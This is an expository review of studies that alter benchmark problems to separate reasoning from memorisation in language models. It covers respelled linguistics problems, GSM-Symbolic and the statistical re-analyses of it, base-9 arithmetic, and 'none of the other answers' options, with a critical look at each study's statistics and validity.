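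- Scores also fell on five problems from 2025 that nobody had yet published online. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 25% to 15%, and GPT-4o from 16% to 9%. These models could not have memorised the answers.

The last result separates memorised answers from prior knowledge of the language, either of which could explain a drop on older problems. A model that knows Finnish has real knowledge rather than a memorised answer key, but that knowledge lets it skip the part that the problem is supposed to test. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) avoided memorised answers in another way, by testing models on unseen problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Members of the Olympiad's jury graded the answers by the rules they use for human contestants. New problems alone can't rule out prior knowledge of the language.

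Khouja and colleagues also did something rare in this field and measured whether their changes made the task harder for people. They randomly assigned 172 people to an original or a respelled version of one of six easy problems. Those with the original scored 21.7% on average and those with the respelled version 16.0%. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance. Guessing would earn 9.2%, so people kept about 54% of their margin above chance:

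$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{16.0 - 9.2}{21.7 - 9.2} \approx 54.$$

On the same six problems, the models' average fell from 27.8% to 15.0%, leaving about 31% of their margin. They lost more than people did, which fits the idea that they had more knowledge of the languages to lose. But Khouja and colleagues also give a second set of averages for these problems. In that set, the models fell only from 45% to 37%, and the reasoning models lost 5.8 points, about as much as people did. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets differ.

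The human result suggests that unfamiliar spelling could account for a good part of the best models' loss. People lost about a quarter of their original score on languages they had never seen, while the headline drop from 59% to 48% is a loss of about a fifth. The comparison is rough because the problems differ and half of the participants did no better than guessing.

Two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists checked a sample of the respelled problems and confirmed that the same steps still solved them. One thought the respelling made the problems slightly harder because they looked less familiar, and the other thought it made no difference. Both found the new spellings disorienting because they knew the originals.

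Khouja and colleagues also report each model's score on the worst respelling of each question. GPT-5 scores 29%, which they take as a sign of brittle reasoning. But any random variation would put the lowest of six scores below their average, so the lower figure is not very informative by itself.

### Restating a problem in another form

In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions for LogiQAte, a benchmark of 1,108 questions. The rewrites changed more than names but were meant to keep the logic and the answer the same. The table shows accuracy before and after rewriting, in per cent, when the models received no worked examples. For family relations, it uses the harder of two levels of rewriting.

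| Task | Change | GPT-5 | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | Premises in a more convoluted form | 98 → 56 | 92 → 68 | 82 → 69 |
| Family relations | A longer chain of relatives | 52 → 45 | 69 → 41 | 49 → 21 |
| Number series | Planet names or codes in place of numbers | 77 → 60 | 60 → 57 | 28 → 6 |
| Directions | Detours that cancel out | 64 → 44 | 62 → 45 | 29 → 17 |

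Most strikingly, GPT-5's score fell from 98% on the original questions to 56% on the rewritten ones. Two undergraduates averaged up to 99% on both sets, so Borah and colleagues conclude that models parse questions without deep understanding.

Some of their own examples undermine this conclusion, because the rewritten statement does not mean the same as the original. They turn "Humans are mammals" into a sentence saying it is false that, if something exists that is not an animal, then there is a human who is not a mammal. An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Writing $A$, $H$ and $M$ for "is an animal", "is a human" and "is a mammal", the new sentence therefore amounts to

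$$\exists x\, \neg A(x) \;\wedge\; \forall x\, \big(H(x) \rightarrow M(x)\big).$$

The second half is the original premise, and the first half adds that something exists that is not an animal. This addition is harmless in most problems, but it is a new claim, and picking out the original premise is a step that the original question did not require.

A more serious problem is that one rewrite in the family puzzles changes the meaning. It replaces "A is the brother of B" with a description of A as the husband of B's sister-in-law. A could be B's brother, but he could also be the husband of B's spouse's sister. A model that does not infer that A and B are siblings is therefore correct. Two annotators checked all the rewrites and mostly agreed, but they could have made the same mistaken assumption.

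The direction puzzles do keep the answer the same. Walking 5 km north and 3 km east leads to the same place as walking 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. But the solver has to track six moves instead of two. A lower score shows that longer problems are harder for the model, which could be true even if it understands directions.

For the number series, one version replaces 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Anyone who reads these as positions in the solar system will get 2, 4, 5 and 6. The strongest version replaces each number with its MD5 hash, a 32-character string that a standard formula produces from it. The strings don't show the pattern in the numbers, and a person could hardly decode them without a computer or a list.

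GPT-5 nevertheless decoded the hashes in one example and found the rule, which was to add successive square numbers. It correctly identified the missing number between 15 and 56 as 31, but answered 141, the number that would come after the end of the series. GPT-5 probably recognised the hashes because it had seen them in training, so this version of the test can reward memorisation.

It is also puzzling that GPT-5 got only 52% of the ordinary family questions right, but 73% when the prompt included worked examples. The marking accepts only an exact match after small corrections to spelling and punctuation, so some of the apparent errors could be correct answers in the wrong format, and the examples may have helped partly by showing the expected one.

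Borah and colleagues also tried to measure memorisation inside Llama 3.1 8B, using a method that predicts whether a text was in a model's training data from the probabilities the model gives its words. The method scored at most about 60% on the original family questions and 82% on the most heavily rewritten ones, where 50% is chance. They interpret the higher score as greater reliance on memory. But they had just written the new versions, so these were much less likely than the originals to be in the training data. The method was probably affected by something else about the rewritten text, such as its repetitive strings of relatives.

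## Changing names, numbers and rules in arithmetic problems

Changing the names in a school arithmetic problem doesn't change the answer, changing the numbers changes the answer but not the method, and changing the rule of addition changes both. The best-known test of the first two kinds of change is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple. They started from GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 school maths problems so popular that many models had probably seen some of it in training.

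### One hundred problems, fifty versions each

The researchers picked 100 of the benchmark's test problems at random and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. In one, a boy has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings his total to 62 toys, so the tube holds 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. A program filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 problems, or 50 versions of the 100-question test. The researchers read ten versions of every template and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

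The study covered 25 models, four from OpenAI and the rest open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The prompt contained eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step solutions. For 22 of the 25 models, the average score on the new versions was lower than the score on the originals. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell from 53% to 41.4%, and o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7%. GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%.

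Changing only the names made little difference to scores, unlike in the stories about television characters. Changing only the numbers lowered scores more, and changing both lowered them most. A model that recalls answers would show this pattern, but so would a model that understands every problem and makes more mistakes with awkward numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't report how often models gave the original problem's answer to a new version, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

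They also made the problems longer. With two extra conditions per problem, the score of Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google model, fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, while o1-preview still scored 94.0%. Scores also varied between the 50 versions of the test, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers would not expect such variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics. They hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

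### How much of a drop could be luck

Some of the variation needs no such explanation. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4 \text{ points}.$$

Over 50 such tests, the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart, so a spread of 15 is unremarkable.

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov made this objection in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). They also looked at whether the drops were statistically significant. By the usual convention, a drop is significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large when nothing had really changed, is below 5%.

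Mirzadeh and colleagues had run a test of this kind and found most of the drops they checked significant, but they treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact, when it's only a sample and could easily be off by several points. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for that uncertainty and found a significant change for just four of the 25 models. Three did worse on the new versions, and one, Llama-3-8B, did better. They also compared scores across two sets of seven less closely related models and got p-values of 0.047 and 0.078, which are weak evidence of a general decline.

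Even the count of four looks doubtful. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' results, Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the original problems, but have exactly the same average (25.6%) and spread on the new ones. The two versions of Llama-3-8B also share an average, 74.6%. These duplicates probably come from a copying error, which would explain both the largest drop in the study (24.4 points for Gemma-7B) and the largest rise (13.6 points for Llama-3-8B). When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez repeated the test in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Gemma-7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new problems, and Llama-3-8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

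Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to the statistical criticism in a later version of their paper. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but reject treating a model's answer as a weighted coin toss. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it under any set of names, and someone who doesn't should fail every time. Gemma-2-9B solved some problems under some sets of names but failed them under others.

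That is fair for renamed problems, where the arithmetic stays the same, but it relies on perfect consistency as the test of reasoning. A model that solves a problem under 48 of 50 sets of names is not an ideal reasoner, but it would be odd to conclude that it isn't reasoning at all.

### Giving each problem its own difficulty

Ivanova and colleagues had only each model's overall scores, not its answers to individual problems. This matters because a model's results on 50 versions of the toy problem are not independent. Suppose a model always solves 70 of the 100 templates and never solves the other 30, so it scores 70% on the 5,000 new problems. If those problems were unrelated, the typical chance error in that score would be 0.65 percentage points. But the model has effectively been tested on only 100 problems, so the typical error is 4.6 points.

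The shared templates are also useful, since they allow a comparison of each original with versions of itself. Długosz and colleagues therefore tested 20 of the open models again, kept every answer, and analysed the answers with a mixed model, a statistical method that gives each template its own difficulty. In the usual shorthand, it is

$$\text{Correct} \sim \text{Variant} + (1 \mid \text{Id}).$$

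"Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and "Id" identifies the template. Written out, with $P$ as the chance of a right answer,

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = a + b \cdot \text{Variant} + u_{\text{Id}}.$$

Here $a$ sets the general level, $u_{\text{Id}}$ is higher for easy templates and lower for hard ones, and $b$ is the effect of being a new version. The odds ratio is $e^b$. If it is 0.5, the odds of a right answer halve, so a model that solves a problem 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) would solve a new version 67% of the time (2 to 1).

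To estimate how much of the result could be due to chance, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, with replacement, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then refitted the statistical model. They did this 2,000 times for each language model, and called an effect significant if fewer than 2.5% of the usable fits gave $b$ the opposite sign from the original estimate.

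Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, but the drop was significant for only eight. The table shows those eight. Its last two columns come from a second analysis, which accounts for the size of the numbers in each problem.

| Model | Originals → new versions | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% → 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
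| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% → 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0% → 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0% → 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% → 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% → 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| Gemma-7B-it | 31.0% → 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% → 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

With 20 separate tests at the 5% level, about one would come out significant by chance. After a standard correction for this, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, which would be very surprising if nothing had changed and the models were unrelated. But many of the models are versions of one another, and all took the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to have convenient numbers, every model would look worse on the new versions.

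### Larger numbers

There is good evidence that the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the toy template draws the total from between 100 and 500, although the original total is 62, so the template could never produce the original problem. They measured how often two models got plain additions right and used this to estimate how often each would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the template's numbers. This difference of 4.5 points compares with a fall of 5.9 points in the model's score in Mirzadeh and colleagues' test. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, the difference between the two estimates was only 0.8 points.

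This was a single template. Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in all the problems and found that those in the new versions were clearly larger overall. They say this contradicts the statement by Mirzadeh and colleagues that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. But Mirzadeh and colleagues had counted the digits in the answers rather than comparing the numbers in the problems, and they reported that three-digit answers had become more common.

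To measure number size, Długosz and colleagues take the logarithm of every whole number written in digits in a problem and add the results:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n.$$

For a problem containing 3, 40 and 120, this gives 0.48 + 1.60 + 2.08 = 4.16. Multiplying all three numbers by ten gives 7.16, because each of the three extra zeros adds 1. The measure ignores fractions and numbers written as words.

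The original problem about toys uses the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62 and has a $\gamma$ of 5.14. One new version has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and a total of 238, which raises $\gamma$ to 7.38. The correct answer is 90. Mistral-7B-Instruct added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148, then subtracted 238 to get −80 and wrote that the problem contained an error. Subtracting the larger number from the smaller one is a more serious mistake than the slip in addition.

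The second analysis adds $\gamma$ to the mixed model, centred on its average:

$$\text{Correct} \sim \text{Variant} + \gamma_c + (1 \mid \text{Id}).$$

For Phi-2, each extra unit of $\gamma$ multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.76. Going from the original toy problem to the version above would multiply the odds by $0.76^{2.24}$, or about 0.54. If Phi-2 solved a problem half the time, it would solve a version with numbers that much larger about 35% of the time.

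With number size accounted for, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models, but this does not mean that number size explains all four drops. Gemma-2B's p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081, above the significance threshold, but its odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49. The estimated effect was therefore nearly as large as before, though less certain. Number size most clearly accounts for a good part of the drop in Phi-3.5-mini, whose odds ratio went from 0.33 to 0.59. It explains none of the drop in Llama-3-8B or Gemma-2-9B.

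Mirzadeh and colleagues played down arithmetic because the equations Gemma-2-9B-it wrote in its solutions were almost as accurate on the new versions (98.3% correct) as on GSM8K (98.9%). But small differences like this build up over a solution. If a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting all of them right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, a drop of 2.3 points. That is much less than the 7.9 points the model lost in Mirzadeh and colleagues' test, but not far from the 3.4 points it lost when Długosz and colleagues repeated it.

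### Putting the question differently

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models the same problems in four other formats. One reworded the solutions in the worked examples. Another arranged the solutions under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran, so the model had to set up the calculation but not carry it out.

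Five of the eight models showed no significant drop in any of these formats. Phi-2's score still dropped significantly in both text formats, but not when it wrote programs. With the simpler program format, its score on the new versions rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, slightly above its 63% on the originals. Evidently it could set up most of the new versions as well as it could the originals, and its drop in the text formats came from calculation errors.

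The other cases are less clear, because a gap can close when scores on the new versions rise or when scores on the originals fall. With the three headings, Gemma-2-9B improved by ten points on the new versions and by three on the originals, which left the two scores almost level. Phi-3.5-mini's gap disappeared with the reworded examples because its score on the originals fell from 87% to 73%, while its score on the new versions fell only from 79.4% to 72.8%. The standard format, which is very common on the internet, may have been helping it to recall the standard problems. Llama-3-8B often returned an empty answer in the text formats and scored 21% at best, so the lack of a significant gap there means very little.

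Długosz and colleagues suggest a separate weakness for each pattern, such as trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they could find was that the models were repeating patterns learned in training. They present these as hypotheses and concede that a model may just be very sensitive to format.

### What the re-analysis leaves standing

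A result that isn't significant does not show that there is no effect. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B lost 7.1 points, with a p-value of 0.078. The plausible range for its odds ratio runs from 0.21 to 1.07, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe drop to a tiny improvement. A test built on 100 original problems is too small to tell which is right. Generating another 50 versions of each problem would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the originals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also warn that the usual method gives error bars that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

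The re-analysis also left out OpenAI's models, mainly because of the cost, and every model in it has fewer than 30 billion parameters. The omission does little to support the original conclusion, since OpenAI's four models had originally lost at most 3.3 points and one had improved. However, the new statistics do not cover the strongest systems of the time.

Some models did fail on problems with new names and numbers. Phi-2 lost a third of its original score, and the drop remained after every correction. But Phi-2 has only 2.7 billion parameters, and Mirzadeh and colleagues drew their conclusion about language models in general. Their data on new names and numbers were too limited to support that conclusion, or to show that the other models reason well.

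### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in another part of the study, where they added to each problem a sentence or clause meant to leave the answer unchanged. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% with these additions, and Phi-3-mini's fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop from the original problems was statistically significant for every model.

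This test adds a misleading cue instead of removing a helpful one, and it is valid only if the added words are irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, checked this. Apple had not released the altered problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses for 1,000 problems, 945 of them usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable solver might take each clause into account, and passed only 117 as irrelevant. In one of the 117, Luis took three unpaid days off in February, but the problem is about a later total. A rejected clause adds that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which would change the score.

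With all the clauses included, the drops were about as large as in 2024. With only the 117 included, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. The version of GPT-4o tested was current when Mirzadeh and colleagues published, so later progress can't explain why it did so well on the filtered problems. It had probably been treating the extra details as if they were mentioned for a reason.

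The filter may have overcorrected by keeping the clauses least likely to mislead anyone. With 117 problems, a drop of a few points could also go unnoticed. A more lenient filter, with Claude Opus as the judge, kept 36% of the clauses, and there was still no clear drop. The answer of 185 kiwis is still wrong, because small kiwis count toward the total.

### Adding in base 9

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change the method for solving it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the method too, in 11 tasks ranging from arithmetic to chess. They reasoned that a model should cope with a changed rule if it has a general grasp of the task, but not if it has learned only the usual version.

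In the arithmetic task, models added two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. Base 9 has no digit 9, and the left-hand digit of a two-digit number counts nines instead of tens. To add 27 and 35:

1. Add the right-hand digits: 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. Add the left-hand digits and the carry: 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.
3. The answer is 63.

In base 9, 27 is twenty-five and 35 is thirty-two. Their sum is fifty-seven, which is six nines and three, written 63. Ordinary addition would give 62. The researchers chose only sums for which the two answers differ, so a model that uses ordinary addition always gets them wrong.

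GPT-4 got 100% of 1,000 sums right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When prompted to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

The model might simply not have understood what "base 9" meant. The researchers tested this by giving it the same instruction and asking only which number comes next, which is much easier. In base 9, 30 comes after 28, because there is no digit 9, and 31 comes after 30. Half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in 8 and half used numbers ending in 0. A model that ignored the instruction would answer 29 and 31 in these examples and get half of all the questions right, so only a score above 50% would suggest that it understood the instruction.

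GPT-4 scored 90%, so it must have got at least 80 of the 100 numbers ending in 8 right. A failure to understand the instruction therefore can't account for most of its wrong sums. On the same check, Claude 1.3 scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, about what they would get by ignoring the instruction. Their scores on the sums themselves, 0.2% and 2.2%, are therefore poor evidence about whether they could add in base 9.

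Greater difficulty is unlikely to explain GPT-4's low score in base 9, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that answers have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and that nobody has an objective measure of difficulty. Base 8 is further from base 10 than base 9 is, and its answers are, if anything, longer, yet GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. It also did better in base 16 (63.0%) than in base 11 (38.4%). Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing and hardly anyone uses the other two, so GPT-4's skill seems to have depended on how much it had read about each base, which would not happen if it used a general method of addition.

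However, GPT-4 could do better than these scores suggest. With one worked example in the prompt, its step-by-step score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 48.1%, and with 16 examples it reached 88.4%. The model couldn't have copied the answers to a thousand other sums from 16 examples, so it must have been applying a procedure. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained, since GPT-4 scored 99.9% in base 10 with the same number of examples. Still, most of the original drop occurred because GPT-4 wasn't using a method that it could pick up from a few examples.

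The table shows GPT-4's step-by-step results on five of the tasks and its score on the check of whether it had understood the new rule.

| Task | New rule | Usual rule → new rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% → 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predict what a program will output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% → 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% → 53.6% | 100% |
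| Complete a set in the card game SET | Exactly two of the three cards must show the same number | 100% → 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% → 82.7% | 97.4% |

Chess is perhaps the clearest of these tests, because swapping the pieces adds no steps and GPT-4 always gave their starting positions correctly. Half of the openings were legal, so its accuracy of 53.6% was barely better than guessing. Performance fell least in the logic task, where the researchers had replaced some words to make the premises false. They suspect that a model could undo the replacement and solve the familiar version, much as some models translated disguised planning problems back into Blocksworld.

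Models still beat chance on most of the tasks under the new rules, and those that did better on the usual version tended to do better on the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and that the same model does some of each. They did not test people, but they expect that people would also do worse at first under an unfamiliar rule and could work out the answers given enough time.

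All four of their models date from 2023, before developers released reasoning models. The newer results for school arithmetic don't show how later models handle changed rules. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as robust at elementary arithmetic, but its problems all used the ordinary rules.

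## Replacing the right option with "none of the other answers"

Most exam questions have no numbers or arithmetic rules to change. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed a change that works for multiple-choice questions on any subject. They replace the text of the right option with "None of the other answers", which is then correct because all the other options are wrong. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, give a simple question that suits this change.

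| What is the chemical symbol for gold? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | **Au** | **None of the other answers** |
| B | Ag | Ag |
| C | Fe | Fe |
| D | Cu | Cu |

A model could pick "Au" in the original question because "gold" and "Au" often appear together in its training data. "None of the other answers" has no such link to gold, so a model can't find it by association. Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that the model must instead reject every other option, which requires understanding the subject. They also expect a model that relies on association to avoid the new option, because exams often include it as a wrong answer.

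The argument has a gap, because memory can still be enough to answer the question even after the change removes the familiar answer as a cue. Someone who has only memorised that the symbol for gold is Au can see that it is missing and choose A, "none of the other answers". Someone who knows the symbols for silver, iron and copper but not gold can also get the question right by elimination.

### A public exam and a private one

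Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested 16 models on 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university entrance questions that had never been public. Both exams were in English and Spanish, with professional translations. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models, in per cent, in each exam's original language.

| Model | MMLU (English) | UNED-Access (Spanish) |
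|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 → 60 | 77 → 65 |
| o3-mini | 89 → 65 | 93 → 79 |
| GPT-4o | 84 → 58 | 84 → 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 → 40 | 89 → 62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 → 29 | 48 → 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 → 9 | 68 → 10 |

On average, the 16 models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access, the private exam. Their average score fell from about 66% to 30% on MMLU and from 69% to 38% on UNED-Access.

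Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the difference between the two exams as a sign of contamination. MMLU has been on the internet for years, and a model that recalls the benchmark's answers should lose more accuracy when it can no longer choose the option it remembers.

The exams also differ in subjects and level, which could easily produce a seven-point gap. More importantly, the models lost half their score on an exam they were very unlikely to have seen, so memorised questions can explain only a small part of the loss. The models could still have been relying on looser associations.

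If recall of the exact text mattered, scores should also drop more in each exam's original language than in translation. The abstract reports this pattern, but the average drops were slightly larger in translation. On MMLU, originally in English, models lost 56.9% of their score in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On UNED-Access, originally in Spanish, they lost 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English. These differences are too small to show that drops are larger in either the original or the translation.

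GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% that guessing would earn on MMLU. A model that didn't know the subject would still sometimes pick the new option by chance, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding it, as the researchers expected. But if the model almost never picks "none of the other answers", we can learn very little from its score about how it got 66% of the original questions right.

Which of the two models held up better also depends on the measure. Llama-2-7B lost a smaller share of its MMLU score than GPT-4o did (27.5% compared with 31%), but it had started only 15 points above chance and kept four of those points. That is about 27% of its margin above chance, while GPT-4o kept about 56% of its own.

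DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, the only reasoning models tested, lost the smallest shares of their MMLU scores. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take this as evidence of better reasoning, but the chance to write out intermediate steps could account for some of the advantage. The prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, so the other models had to reject three options without writing anything, while the reasoning models could work through the options before replying.

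### Sixty-eight medical questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. They had a clinician check whether the new option was correct and kept only the 68 questions where it was. They asked every model to reason step by step.

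| Model | Original | Changed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The reasoning models again did best, this time against models that could also write out their steps, which makes it harder to attribute their advantage to the prompt alone. But the sample is small, and DeepSeek-R1's drop was six questions.

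Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through medical questions should score the same on both versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. The commentary *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) repeats this argument and proposes using the test on newer models.

But replacing the right option also changes the task. In one of the questions, the right answer was originally "Reassurance". A model that rates reassurance somewhat above the alternatives can answer the original correctly, but to answer the new version it has to be confident enough to reject every other option. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the model had only partial knowledge, rather than that it had memorised the question or matched it to a familiar pattern.

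### Questions that don't suit the change

The clinician's check matters because replacing the right option can spoil a question. Tam and colleagues give an example from MMLU that asks what to call an unborn vertebrate once it has developed the basic structure of its kind. The options are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus, and the right answer is a fetus. Without that option, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice because it is the stage just before, so a model that picks it may still understand the subject.

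Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which MMLU questions were suitable for this replacement. On average, it judged 73% of science and mathematics questions suitable, 57% of humanities questions and 50% of social science questions. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o and human judges agreed on only 72.4% of a sample of 200 questions, but they are broadly in line with the 68 out of 100 questions that passed the clinician's check.

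Sánchez Salido and colleagues had used a simpler filter, a script that searched for options such as "all of the above", and kept about 95% of MMLU, so they probably marked many defensible answers as wrong. If only 60% of the questions suited the replacement, a perfect solver who chose the best remaining option on the rest would score 60%. On English MMLU, o3-mini scored 65% and GPT-4o scored 58%.

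### Students find it harder too

Accuracy still drops when the test uses only questions suited to this replacement. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on the suitable MMLU questions, with step-by-step reasoning, and average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0% when "none of the other answers" replaced the right option.

They also cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. The students lost 32% of their original score. DeepSeek-V3 lost 28%, going from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 33%, going from 89.9% to 60.3%. The average model lost 53%.

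The students' scores probably fell because the format is harder, not because they had memorised the exam. That extra difficulty is an auxiliary demand when the aim is to measure knowledge of a subject. The comparison is loose, because the students answered different questions from the models, but it shows that a fall of about a third is not unique to language models. It does not explain the much larger losses of the weaker models.

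The drop varied widely by subject. Tam and colleagues report a fall of 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics. Their abstract gives 14.6% and 48.1%, possibly because those figures are percentage points rather than shares of the original score.

In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer and see that it isn't on the list. One suitable question describes a linear transformation that takes the point (1, 2) to (2, 3) and (−1, 2) to (2, −3), and asks where it takes (2, 1). The answer is (1, 6), and no other point is nearly right. In business ethics, the usual method is to compare the options and choose the best, which gives no clear signal when the right one is missing.

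This pattern fits two explanations. Models may calculate answers in mathematics but rely on word associations in ethics, or "none of the above" may be harder to justify when an answer can be partly right.

### Solving the problem and choosing the wrong option

Separating the two explanations requires checking whether the model could solve the problem. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, using 300 school maths problems from GSM8K. Each problem had four wrong numerical answers and a fifth option, "Something else", which was always right. People then checked whether every step in the models' solutions was correct.

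| Model | Right answer with no options | Correct reasoning with options | Chose "Something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 76.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7% | 54.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-3.5 solved 80% of the problems but chose the right option for only 16.7%, so on at least 63% of them it worked out the answer but didn't select "Something else". Some models recalculated repeatedly to get one of the listed numbers. A low score on this test doesn't show that a model can't do the mathematics, although GPT-3.5 could still have learned some of its solutions from contaminated data.

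GPT-4o had no such difficulty, and chose "Something else" slightly more often than it reasoned correctly. A wrong calculation usually gives a number that isn't on the list, so a model can make a mistake and still choose the right option. The gap was much larger on a set of simple deduction problems, where GPT-4o chose "Something else" 83.7% of the time but reasoned correctly only 41.8% of the time. The format can therefore also make a model look better than it is.

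The wording of the option also matters. Tam and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32.3% when the right option read "None of the above" and 13.4% when it read "Answer not found". GPT-4o mini scored 47.6% and 37.6% with the same two phrases. Neither phrase relates to the subject of the questions, so losing a familiar answer can't explain the difference in scores.

Tam and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on the format. They used practice questions in which "None of the above" was the right option, a wrong option or absent. The model wrote eight answers to each question. The researchers kept the questions that had produced both right and wrong answers, and trained the model to prefer its right answers.

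| Type of question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| "None of the above" is right | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" is wrong | 64.1% | 54.7% |

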